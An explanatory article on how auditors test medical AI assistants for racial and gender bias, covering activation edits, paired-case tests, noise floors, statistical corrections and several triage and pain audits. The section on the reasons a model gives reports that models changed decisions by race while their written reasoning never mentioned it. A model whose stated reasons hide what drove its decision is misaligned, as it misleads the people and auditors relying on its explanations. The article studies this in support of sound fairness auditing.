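Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, and v · u measures how strongly the activations point in that direction. The constant b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white applicants average 2 along the race direction and texts about Black applicants average 4, the edit sets every résumé's value along that direction to 3 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

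This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in all four open models the researchers edited, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, which suggests that the direction captured more than names. The edits also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

It isn't clear why this edit worked so much better than the one on clinical notes. The studies used different models, tasks and editing methods, and race may be harder to separate from the relevant facts in a medical record than in a résumé. Karvonen and Marks also describe an earlier edit, by Nguyen and Tan, that cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompts followed a different template. So an edit that works on one task needs testing again on the task the hospital will use the model for.

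### The reasons a model gives

Asking a model why it gave an answer would be much easier, but its explanation may leave out what changed the decision. In the belligerence experiment, strengthening the race feature changed the answers, yet none of the models' reasoning mentioned race. One patient's risk went from "no" to "yes", and the new explanation cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

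Karvonen and Marks found the same in commercial models. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning in those cases made ordinary comments about qualifications and never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter who read it would have seen no sign of a group difference.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable when a model needs the steps to reach its answer, as it probably does when calculating eGFR. If the model writes out the equation, an auditor can redo the arithmetic and see whether a race multiplier was used. An auditor can't check a judgment about whether a patient is dangerous or needs a painkiller in this way, because many plausible reasons could support either answer.

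### Access to the model

All the edits described here were made to open models, whose developers publish the weights. Karvonen and Marks measured hiring gaps in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they could not edit those models' activations. A hospital that buys a proprietary assistant usually can't either, and a race feature found in a small open model is weak evidence about a different, much larger model. Unless the developer grants access, outside auditors can only study the answers, for example by changing a patient's race in an otherwise identical case.

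## Paired-case tests: changing only the patient's identity

In a paired-case test, an auditor gives a model the same case twice, changing only the patient's group, and compares the answers. The method comes from research on hiring. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers called back more applicants with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones, although the résumés were otherwise identical. A model is easier to test this way than an employer, because the auditor can send it both versions in separate conversations, as many times as the budget allows.

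### Building and comparing the pairs

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether models repeat a pattern from human medicine, in which minority patients get less treatment for pain than white patients. One of their cases is a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the left flank, who is pacing the room and grimacing. In a pilot, the cases also stated the patient's own pain rating, and the four models copied that number in 61 to 100 percent of their answers. A copied number can't show bias, so the researchers removed the ratings.

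Each case appeared with eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The identity cue was either an explicit label, such as "Black woman", or a name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The models replied in a fixed format with a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a decision about opioids. This format makes answers easy to compare, but it could hide a bias that would show in a longer reply.

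Keeping everything except the patient's identity the same takes care. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which one prompt had extra wording for the reference patient only, which made two of the six outcomes unusable.

A model's output is partly random, so one answer per version is not enough. Young and Matthews ran each version three or five times. Most runs used a seed, a number meant to fix the model's random choices, so that those choices would be the same for both patients in a pair. The researchers then subtracted the answer for a white man from the answer for each other identity. In the larger of their two studies, they averaged these differences within each case before averaging across cases, because another run of the same case adds less information than a new case.

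The last step is to allow for the number of comparisons. Young and Matthews made 1,386. If identity made no difference and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 69 would look significant by chance. That figure is only a rough guide because the comparisons overlap, but it shows why auditors need a stricter rule. For a small family of tests, one common rule is the Holm correction. With seven identities to compare against the white man, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by 7, or about 0.007, the next below 0.05 divided by 6, and so on. For very large sets, auditors often use a looser rule that limits the expected share of false findings among those they report.

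### How often a model disagrees with itself

A model may give different answers for the same patient on two runs, and the rate at which it does so is the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it by giving one model 16 invented cases ten times each and recording six decisions per run, such as whether to admit the patient. Across all pairs of runs of the same case, 8.7 percent of the decisions differed. The rate was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for urging caution with controlled substances, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. An auditor therefore can't use a noise floor measured on another model or another question.

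Suppose re-asking the same question changes 8.7 percent of a model's answers, and changing the patient's race changes 10 percent, with 500 pairs of each kind. The standard error of the gap between those rates is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.087 \times 0.913}{500} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

The gap is 1.3 percentage points and its standard error is about 1.8, so chance could easily have produced it. The auditor would need about 4,000 pairs of each kind for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error.

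The pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how noise can be mistaken for bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but 5 of 24 also changed when the description stayed the same.

Auditors can reduce the noise, but not always remove it, by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated the disagreements in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model they reached through an online service still changed 2.3 percent of its decisions. A test at zero temperature may also be a poor guide to how an assistant behaves at a higher one.

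The two rates also have to come from the same kind of comparison. When Young and Matthews asked one small Google model the same question with a new random seed, its decision about strong opioids changed 17.9 percent of the time. When they changed the patient's labeled identity and used a different seed for each patient, the decision changed 19.3 percent of the time, which is close to the rate from changing the seed alone. When they changed the identity but kept the seed, it changed only 5.7 percent of the time. Comparing that figure with the 17.9 percent would wrongly suggest that changing the patient made the model more consistent.

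### Which patient does better

A change rate doesn't show which patients the changes favored. Suppose changing a patient's race alters the opioid decision in 50 of 500 pairs, a change rate of 10 percent. If the white patient got the opioid in 25 of those pairs and the Black patient in the other 25, the two groups got opioids equally often. If the white patient got it in 40 and the Black patient in 10, white patients got opioids 6 percentage points more often.

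McNemar's test checks whether answers change more often in one direction than the other. It uses only the pairs whose answers changed, and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. With 50 such pairs, a fair coin would give a split of 33 to 17 or more uneven about 3 percent of the time, and would almost never give 40 to 10.

The change rate is also a poor detector of real differences. For a single case, let *p* be the probability that the model recommends a treatment and *f* how often it changes its own answer when asked again. For patients A and B, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

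$$\text{expected change rate} = \frac{f_A + f_B}{2} + (p_A - p_B)^2$$

Suppose a model recommends an opioid to the white patient 50 percent of the time and to the Black patient 40 percent of the time. Its noise floors for the two patients are 50 and 48 percent. The expected change rate is the average of the two, 49 percent, plus the square of the gap in treatment (0.1 squared, or 1 percent), which comes to 50 percent. The ten-point gap raises the change rate by only one point, so a change rate no higher than the noise floor does not show that the model is fair.

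Testing the direction has a weakness too, because the differences can cancel out if a model favors white patients in some kinds of case and Black patients in others.

### Triage answers that change with gender

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an earlier audit by the same two researchers, had five models assign emergency patients a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers built 9,346 pairs of cases from real records at a Boston hospital. The two cases in each pair differed in the patient's gender and in an invented first name chosen to match it. The assigned priority differed in 9.9 to 43.8 percent of pairs, depending on the model. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat anything above 5 percent as more than random variation, so all five models failed.

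The audit contains a better check than the 5 percent rule. In one condition, the researchers removed the name, gender and age from every case to see whether that would reduce bias. This should have made the two cases in each pair identical, so any difference between their answers was noise. The table compares this condition with the one that left the identities in. For the condition with identities, the last column gives the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating divided by the number in which the man did.

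| Model | Answers changed, identities shown | Answers changed, identities removed | Woman less urgent ÷ man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, swapping the patient's gender changed no more answers than noise did, or only slightly more. This estimate of noise is approximate, because cases without an age may be harder to judge and so produce less stable answers. Still, the change rates for these three models are not good evidence that gender affected their answers.

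The direction of the changes is good evidence of bias in DeepSeek. It gave the woman the less urgent rating in about 8.2 percent of pairs and the man in 3.8 percent. With identities removed, the changes split evenly. Among chest pain cases, the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10, which resembles the undertreatment of women with heart disease in medicine. Nemotron's answers changed almost four times as often as DeepSeek's, but the split was nearly even, at 21.0 and 22.8 percent. An auditor who ranked the models by change rate would have put Nemotron far above DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek showed the clearest bias.

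Gender seems to have affected GPT-4.1-Nano's answers, since fewer of them changed once the researchers removed the identities, but neither sex clearly came out ahead. The changes can still matter, because a patient who gets lower priority because of gender is not helped when the same happens to a patient of the other sex.

### Differences across 1.7 million answers

The broadest of these audits, *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (Mahmud Omar and colleagues, 2025), gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real and half invented. Each case appeared once without an identity and once with each of 31 labels for race, income, housing, sexuality and other traits. The models produced 1.7 million answers.

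The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labeled high-income. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. That figure compares the models with a clinical standard, so it may partly reflect a tendency to recommend these assessments too often for all patients.

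Random noise is unlikely to explain these results, because it averages out over so many answers. Omar and colleagues also ran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this shows the overall rates were stable, but individual answers can still change often when overall rates are stable. It is harder to tell whether every difference was an error, since a doctor might have good reason to plan differently for a patient with no home to recover in.

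### Does the reasoning change?

An assistant could reach the same diagnosis for two patients through different reasoning. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *MEDEQUALQA* by changing only the pronouns in 2,000 medical questions to produce male, female and gender-neutral versions. They also made versions with one important symptom or condition removed, for about 69,000 questions in all. GPT-4.1 explained its diagnosis for each. The researchers used software to score how similar the explanations were in meaning when the pronouns differed, with 1 for the same meaning.

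The average score was above 0.8, but about 5 percent of pairs scored below roughly 0.73. The researchers read samples of pairs near that cutoff. In some pairs, GPT-4.1 had treated a different symptom as decisive or left out a step in the patient's care, while in others only the tone had changed.

The study shows that the explanations varied, but not that the pronouns caused the variation. The main results don't include a baseline for how much GPT-4.1's explanations vary when the question stays exactly the same. Two such explanations might also score 0.85, or occasionally 0.7. The team also used other AI models to rewrite the pronouns and repair the grammar, which may have introduced further changes.

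### What the pain audit could rule out

Young and Matthews' pain audit had very different results from the triage audits. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, each configuration being one model at one reasoning setting, on six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a public dataset written by a clinical expert. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole set, but six did when the researchers corrected only within each group of seven identities. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a white man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often, the reverse of the pattern in human care.

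A test can fail to find a difference because none exists or because there is too little data to detect one. To show that any difference is negligible, an auditor must choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then show that the data rule out anything bigger. The pain audit did this by checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval lay entirely inside the margin. If the interval for a difference in opioid offers runs from −4 to +8 percentage points, the audit has found no difference, and it has shown equivalence within 10 points but not within 5.

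The evidence of equivalence was strong for pain ratings but weaker for opioid decisions. Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within 1 point on the 10-point scale, and 237 of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases were equivalent within a quarter of a point. Of the 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid, 229 were equivalent within 10 percentage points but only 170 within 5. For the high dose, 118 were equivalent within 5 percentage points. On the six other cases, the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in recommendations for strong opioids.

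Auditors can also report the smallest difference they would probably have detected. For an 80 percent chance of detection, that is about 2.8 standard errors. In the earlier example with 500 pairs of each kind, that is about 5 percentage points. The noise floor was 8.7 percent, so changing the patient's race would have had to alter about 14 percent of answers for the audit to have that chance of detecting the effect.

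The choice of cases also limited the audit. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered an opioid to the white male patient at least 95 percent of the time, so no other group could be offered one much more often. The reference answer in all 50 cases was a low dose of the opioid, so the audit could not show whether a model would wrongly refuse an opioid to one group when the correct answer varied.

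Recommendations differed much more between models than between patients. One configuration recommended the high dose for the white male patient in 6 percent of responses, and another did so in 93 percent. The same small Google model recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through an online service than as a compressed copy on the researchers' computer. Prompt formatting also differed, so compression may not be the reason. A hospital can't assume that an audit of one copy of a model applies to the copy it uses.

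### Labels, names and dialect

Explicit labels make it easy to control what changes, but few patients tell an assistant their race and sex. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue in 14.8 million prompts. In the prompts, users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The correct answer never depended on race or gender.

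The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models guessed Black when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Identity cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation with a Black user | Under 2% | Under 2% |

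A test that uses names may therefore find no difference because the model seldom connects the name with a race. But a cue can also affect an answer when the model doesn't connect it with a race. A third model, OLMo 2, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers differed more between that dialect and standard English than either other model's did. Dialect changes the words and grammar of the question, and the model may have been responding to those.

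In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic that Tonneau and colleagues examined, at least one cue favored Black users and another favored white users, by margins that chance is unlikely to explain. An audit with a single cue would have got the direction of the racial difference wrong 32 percent of the time, and the direction of the gender difference wrong 23 percent of the time, judged against the direction found by most cues. Some of these reversals may be too small to affect anyone, because with so many prompts even tiny differences can be statistically clear, and the name cues mostly showed little difference between Black and white users. They still show that an auditor can't use one cue to stand for every way a person might reveal their race.

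The choice of names can also affect the results. In the pain audit, one model gave slightly higher pain ratings to every other group than to white men when names were the only cue. Young and Matthews had used two names for each group. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit that used only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against white men. The differences are small and the researchers did not test them formally, but using several names takes little extra work.

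Gender words and names can also affect different models differently. In the triage audit, Young and Matthews changed each separately. With DeepSeek, changing the gender words alone produced less urgent ratings for women, while switching to another name of the same gender and race did not consistently raise or lower the ratings. With Gemini, changing the gender words alone had no consistent effect, and women received less urgent ratings only when the name changed too. The Gemini result is harder to interpret because the separate tests ran through a different online service from the main test.

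### Ratings and rankings

The form of the question can affect a model's answers as much as the demographic cue. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. According to Young and Matthews, none of the 36 preplanned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. But switching between rating people and ranking them produced effects about as large as the demographic ones.

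One plausible reason is that only ratings allow ties. A model that gives two patients 8 out of 10 shows no difference between them. If it has to put one first, a very slight preference, or a tendency to choose whoever comes first in the prompt, could decide the order. Auditors should choose the format that matches how people will use the assistant. Rankings are the better test when it will help allocate something scarce, while ratings are closer to advice for one patient at a time.

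### Why the audits disagree

Different statistical methods explain part of the conflict. The triage audit's main figures are change rates, which include noise, whereas the pain audit compared average answers and corrected for the number of tests. If the triage audit had reported only the direction of its changes, it would have found a clear bias against women in two of the five models instead of a failure in all five. This weaker result would still conflict with the pain audit.

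The tasks probably account for more of the difference. In the pain audit, the medical details of the case explained 79 to 99 percent of the variation in pain ratings on Q-Pain, which left little for identity to influence. A choice between two adjacent triage levels is often close, so a small influence can change it. The audits also looked at different groups. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 triage study by Jarrett and colleagues in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led models to change priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. Some of Omar and colleagues' results, such as those for homeless patients, may fit the same pattern.

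Newer training may have reduced the most obvious racial bias. Q-Pain found differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while a later study found none when it tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real pain cases. But DeepSeek-V3.1, which is newer than GPT-4, still gave women less urgent ratings.

Young and Matthews suspected that explicit labels would lead models to suppress a bias that names would reveal. But names revealed no bias against minority patients. The models' slight tendency to rate Black patients' pain higher was weaker with names than with labels, which would fit models that respond mainly to the explicit word. They did not test dialect, which produced some of the largest differences in the study by Tonneau and colleagues.

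To separate these explanations, a study would have to give the same models both the triage and the pain cases, with the same cues and statistics. None of these studies did that, and none included the most capable assistants available in late 2026.

### Equal answers can be equally wrong

A paired-case test checks whether two patients get the same answer, but it can't show whether that answer is right. In the pain audit, the expert's answer was always the low dose, but one small Llama model gave almost every patient the high dose. It treated the groups alike while matching the expert only 5 percent of the time. A model that undertreated everyone's pain would also pass. Detecting either error requires known correct answers, and detecting when a model wrongly gives everyone the same answer also requires cases where the advice should differ.

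The test also doesn't check whether the facts of the case are equally accurate for both patients. Suppose two patients with pneumonia both have an oximeter reading of 94 percent. An assistant that tells both that their oxygen is fine passes the test. But if one of them has dark skin, that patient's reading is more likely to be falsely high, so the same reassurance is riskier.

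## Assistants' accuracy by group: known answers and real conversations

To compare an assistant's accuracy across groups, an auditor needs cases with known answers, just as researchers needed arterial blood tests to find the oximeter's error. The known answer may be an expert's diagnosis, a biopsy result or a record of what later happened to the patient. The auditor scores the assistant's answers against the known ones, separately for each group.

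### Identical answers, unequal misses

An assistant can pass every paired-case test and still miss more disease in one group, because real patients' symptoms may differ between groups. The table uses invented data for a disease that causes either typical or unusual symptoms. The assistant sends everyone with typical symptoms to hospital and nobody with unusual ones, whatever their group.

| | Group A | Group B |
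|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with typical symptoms | 80 | 50 |
| Ill patients with unusual symptoms | 20 | 50 |
| Answers that change when the auditor swaps the group | 0 | 0 |
| Ill patients missed | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

A model could learn such a rule from textbooks that mostly describe the disease as it appears in group A.

The reverse can also happen. In their triage audit, Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek gave women less urgent ratings than men in otherwise identical cases. Yet when they compared the ratings with the hospital's admissions, the calibration gap between the sexes was only 0.013. Doctors decide who is admitted, so one possible reason is that the hospital's doctors also treated women's cases as less urgent.

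Nurses' triage scores are a doubtful answer key for the same reason. Young and Matthews cite Schrader and Lewis, who found that African American patients received less urgent scores and waited longer than matched white patients. An auditor who graded a model against scores like these would mark it down for correcting the disparity.

Accuracy tests also need many patients. If a model truly misses 20 percent of ill patients in one group and 25 percent in the other, the auditor would need about 560 ill patients per group for that gap to be twice its standard error, and adding healthy patients would not help.

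### Exam questions rewritten to cause errors

*FairMedQA* (2025) tests models on multiple-choice medical questions with known answers. It contains 4,806 pairs of questions built from 801 clinical cases. The two versions in each pair describe patients from different groups. Across twelve models, accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

The researchers searched for versions of each case that would cause errors, so these gaps don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use. One AI model rewrote each case to add an identity and some background, and another answered it. If the answer wasn't biased, the first model used that feedback to rewrite the case again, for up to three rounds.

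The added background can also change the medical evidence. In one example, a man has lost some hearing after chemotherapy, and the model has to work out which drug he received and how it acts. The drug is cisplatin, which cross-links DNA. One version describes a white man treated at a nationally recognized cancer center. The other describes a Black man who was treated at a community clinic and was ineligible for certain standard regimens because of insurance limits. Cisplatin is a standard drug, so this detail makes the correct answer seem less likely. A model that gets only the second version wrong may be responding to this detail instead of the man's race.

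In an earlier version of the benchmark, which tested five models, GPT-4.1 answered correctly only for the white patient in 16.2 percent of pairs, and its accuracy was 14.9 points higher for white patients. It must therefore have been correct only for the Black patient in about 1.3 percent. Random variation would not produce such an uneven split, but a search for harmful rewrites could. When the researchers only made the original questions neutral, for example by changing "man" to "patient", no model's answers changed significantly.

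The benchmark is more useful for comparing models on the same questions. Qwen-Max had a racial gap of 29.1 points, about twice that of GPT-4.1. Qwen-Max was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on every set of rewritten questions but had larger gaps, so a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its gap between groups. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage, though, because it wrote the questions used in this comparison.

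Other tests count changed answers without separating improvements from errors. Young and Matthews cite a study by Purkayastha and colleagues in which adding a demographic description changed 20.3 percent of answers to exam questions across six models. Some of those changes could have corrected wrong answers, and others may only be noise.

FairMedQA uses only text, but patients can also send an assistant a photograph of a rash or mole. Paired cases work badly for photographs because darkening a picture doesn't reproduce how a disease would look on dark skin. Inflammation that looks red on light skin, for example, can look purple or gray on dark skin. The auditor instead needs photographs of different patients whose diagnoses have been confirmed, such as by biopsy for suspected cancers, and has to report accuracy for each skin tone. If 90 of 100 photographs show light skin and a model gets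 90 percent of those right but 60 percent of the other 10, its overall accuracy is 87 percent, which hides the gap. The photographs for each skin tone also need to be about equally difficult. If those of dark skin show rarer diseases, the auditor can't separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of rarity.

### Triage choices checked against what happened

Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested AI models' triage decisions, using patients' later health to determine the correct answers. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they took emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. The researchers asked three open models which patient in each pair should get priority. Given only neutral clinical information,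 all three did much better than chance at choosing the patient who later deteriorated.

The researchers then added a detail to that patient's record and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and both hospitals' records, in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5 percent. Homelessness, substance use and age also caused harm, according to Young and Matthews, while race, language and insurance status did not consistently cause harm.

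The researchers knew the patients' outcomes, so they could check that the models' original choices were good, but the details they added were not facts about these patients. Suppose frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally ill. A model that lowered their priority might then make better choices on average in a real emergency department. This test would still count every resulting switch as harmful, because the researchers attached the label to a patient they already knew would get worse. To find out whether such a label helps or hurts overall, they would need patients whose original records contained it.

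Stigmatizing descriptions also caused more harmful switches than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the two descriptions sometimes differed in facts as well as tone. One comparison set "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient faces different medical risks, so tone alone doesn't explain the difference in harmful switches.

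The finding on race is reassuring about the effect of race labels in a record, but it doesn't show that the models detect deterioration equally well in the real Black and white patients at these hospitals. The two groups may differ in their symptoms or in how much doctors had written about them.

A similar audit is harder to interpret because it had no data on outcomes. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) had open models rate the urgency of children's emergency cases. With one model, stating that the child had stable housing changed 18.75 percent of ratings, almost always to a less urgent level. Stating that the child had unstable housing or was homeless changed 18.18 percent, mostly to a more urgent level, which is the opposite of the harm Jarrett's team found. The extra urgency could be sensible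 caution or an error, and only the children's outcomes could show which.

### The person asking

In all these tests, the group is that of a patient described in a case. When patients write to an assistant themselves, their spelling, dialect and language can also indicate their group. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) calls fairness toward the user "first-person fairness" and fairness toward people whom an AI system ranks or judges "third-person fairness".

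A good result on questions with known answers doesn't guarantee a good result in real conversations. Jarrett's team found no consistent harm from adding a patient's language to the record, but the rest of the record stayed in the same medical English. A patient who writes in a second language may leave out a symptom or choose a word that makes it sound milder.

A test with known answers could start with a case whose urgency physicians have agreed on. People who speak different dialects and languages would rewrite it in their own words, and the auditor would check whether the assistant's advice became less accurate. Physicians should also judge the rewritten versions. If they make the same mistakes as the assistant, the rewriting probably lost medical information. If only the assistant does worse, it is probably reacting to the way the person writes.

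Research suggests that models react somewhat to style. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect changed models' answers to practical questions, including whether to see a doctor, though a changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one. Young and Matthews cite research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. They plan to extend their English-language pain audit using PAINT, a collection of texts about pain in four languages. Clinicians have checked the pain descriptions in PAINT, so it could also supply known answers.

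### When the advice should differ

A model that ignores every patient's group would do well on most fairness tests. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike. The researchers built eight sets of 2,000 questions each to measure what they call "difference awareness", the ability to recognize when groups should be treated differently.

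In half of the questions in each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. One legal question concerns a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The store may forbid an applicant to wear a baseball cap but must allow a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religion.

The main score uses only the questions on which the groups should differ:

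$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{A + B + C}$$

Here A is the number of correct answers, B is the number of times the model picks the wrong group, and C is the number of times it answers that there is no difference. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0, and random guessing scores about one-third. A second score, contextual awareness, penalizes a model for distinguishing between groups when it shouldn't. An auditor needs both scores, because a model that finds differences everywhere could do well on the first one.

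Wang and colleagues tested ten models and concluded that difference awareness is separate from what the usual fairness tests measure. Some methods for reducing bias, including prompts that tell a model to avoid bias, made difference awareness worse.

None of the eight sets is medical, but the same design would suit medical advice. For example, a doctor could ask whether a patient needs a genetic test before starting the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. The answer should depend on the patient's ancestry, because the US label recommends testing patients with ancestry from populations where a particular variant of the HLA-B gene is common, mainly in parts of Asia. Carriers of the variant are more likely to have a life-threatening skin reaction to the drug. In the other question, the doctor could ask for a patient's eGFR under the 2021 kidney equation, which ancestry should not affect.

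Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which depend on values. What the carbamazepine label recommends and what result the 2021 equation gives are descriptive questions. Whether laboratories should use that equation is partly normative.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models may have learned about group differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. In its tests, having models identify the relevant differences before making a decision significantly improved results across ten models and four benchmarks. If the explanation is right, an auditor who finds a wrong answer should test the model on the underlying fact separately, to see whether it lacks the knowledge or failed to use it. The method could also lead a model to treat irrelevant differences as relevant, so it needs testing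 on questions where the groups should get the same answer.

Some cases are harder because a patient's group matters to one part of the advice but not another. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same symptoms: a persistent headache, blurred vision, other visual disturbances and morning nausea. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to the emergency room.

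| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models usually diagnosed the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a buildup of pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they still listed a tumor or other mass as a possibility. At age 65, the difference between women and men disappeared.

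The models' answers were right that the condition is more common in young women but wrong about how that affects urgency. Doctors diagnose it only after a scan has ruled out causes such as a tumor or a blood clot, and the condition itself can damage a patient's sight. Suppose an urgent scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of a dangerous cause is above 2 percent. If being a young woman lowers that chance from 30 to 15 percent, the advice should still be to get an urgent scan. Wong proposes that triage systems assess urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis.

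Wong's test used one set of symptoms, with 30 runs for each combination of model, age and sex. The repeated runs make chance a very unlikely explanation for the gaps, but they can't show how often the models make this mistake with other symptoms.

### Names in ChatGPT conversations

All these tests use questions that researchers wrote or adapted. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI instead used messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, which can store a user's first name and use it in later conversations. They took the first message of a conversation and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. They could not do this with a whole conversation, because a different first response might have led the user to write something else.

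The study covered millions of conversations, six OpenAI models, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal information and had a language model read the conversations and report only overall statistics. Human raters saw only examples from public collections of chats. They largely agreed with the language model about gender stereotypes but less so about racial ones, so the racial results are less reliable.

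The main measure was a net rate of harmful stereotypes, which allows for randomness in the responses. Suppose Mary gets advice about nursing and John about medicine in 30 of 10,000 pairs, and the reverse happens in 22. The net rate is the difference, 8 in 10,000, or 0.08 percent. The study found overall rates below 0.1 percent for gender. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2 percent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the other models, it was below 1 percent on every task.

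Eloundou and colleagues also found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of responses, including accuracy. This finding bears more directly on whether some users get worse advice, but an average over all kinds of conversation could hide a problem in the small share about urgent symptoms. The researchers analyzed 66 common tasks separately, but these covered only about a third of prompts.

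Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for responses they prefer, seems to have removed much of the bias. Before this training, the models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times as large. When a user asked for "44:4", the earlier GPT-4o-mini gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants, and gave Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After the training, it gave both the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

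Although the study used real messages, it was still a paired-case test. Changing the name on a message leaves its wording and topic unchanged, so the test can't detect whether a model responds worse to the way some groups write. Outsiders can't reproduce the results because the conversations are private, but OpenAI published how its models receive users' custom instructions so that other researchers can test names and profiles.

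### What conversation logs leave out

Conversation logs show what people ask, how they phrase it and whether they come back with another question. A developer could use them to count how often users describe chest pain, then check whether the assistant asks the same follow-up questions when users write in different languages. To measure accuracy by group, the developer would also need to know each user's group and correct diagnosis.

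Few users state their race, and guessing it from a name or writing style makes real gaps look smaller. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice to 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group. If the developer misclassifies 20 percent of each group, the measured rates are 12 and 18 percent, so a 10-point gap looks like 6 points. The guesses may also be worst for people whose names or dialects are less typical of their group, and their experience may differ from everyone else's. Asking users for their race would give better data, but some would refuse, and the developer would then hold more sensitive information.

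The missing outcomes are a bigger obstacle. Someone who was wrongly told to stay at home may thank the assistant and never write again, and the log would look the same as if the advice had been right. Users who return to complain are not a random sample. A developer could have physicians grade the responses, but the physicians would see only what the user wrote, so they could miss a disease if the user described the symptoms badly.

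Research on triage has the same gap. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage published from 2010 to 2025. The findings on equity were projections that depended on assumptions, not observations of what happened to patients.

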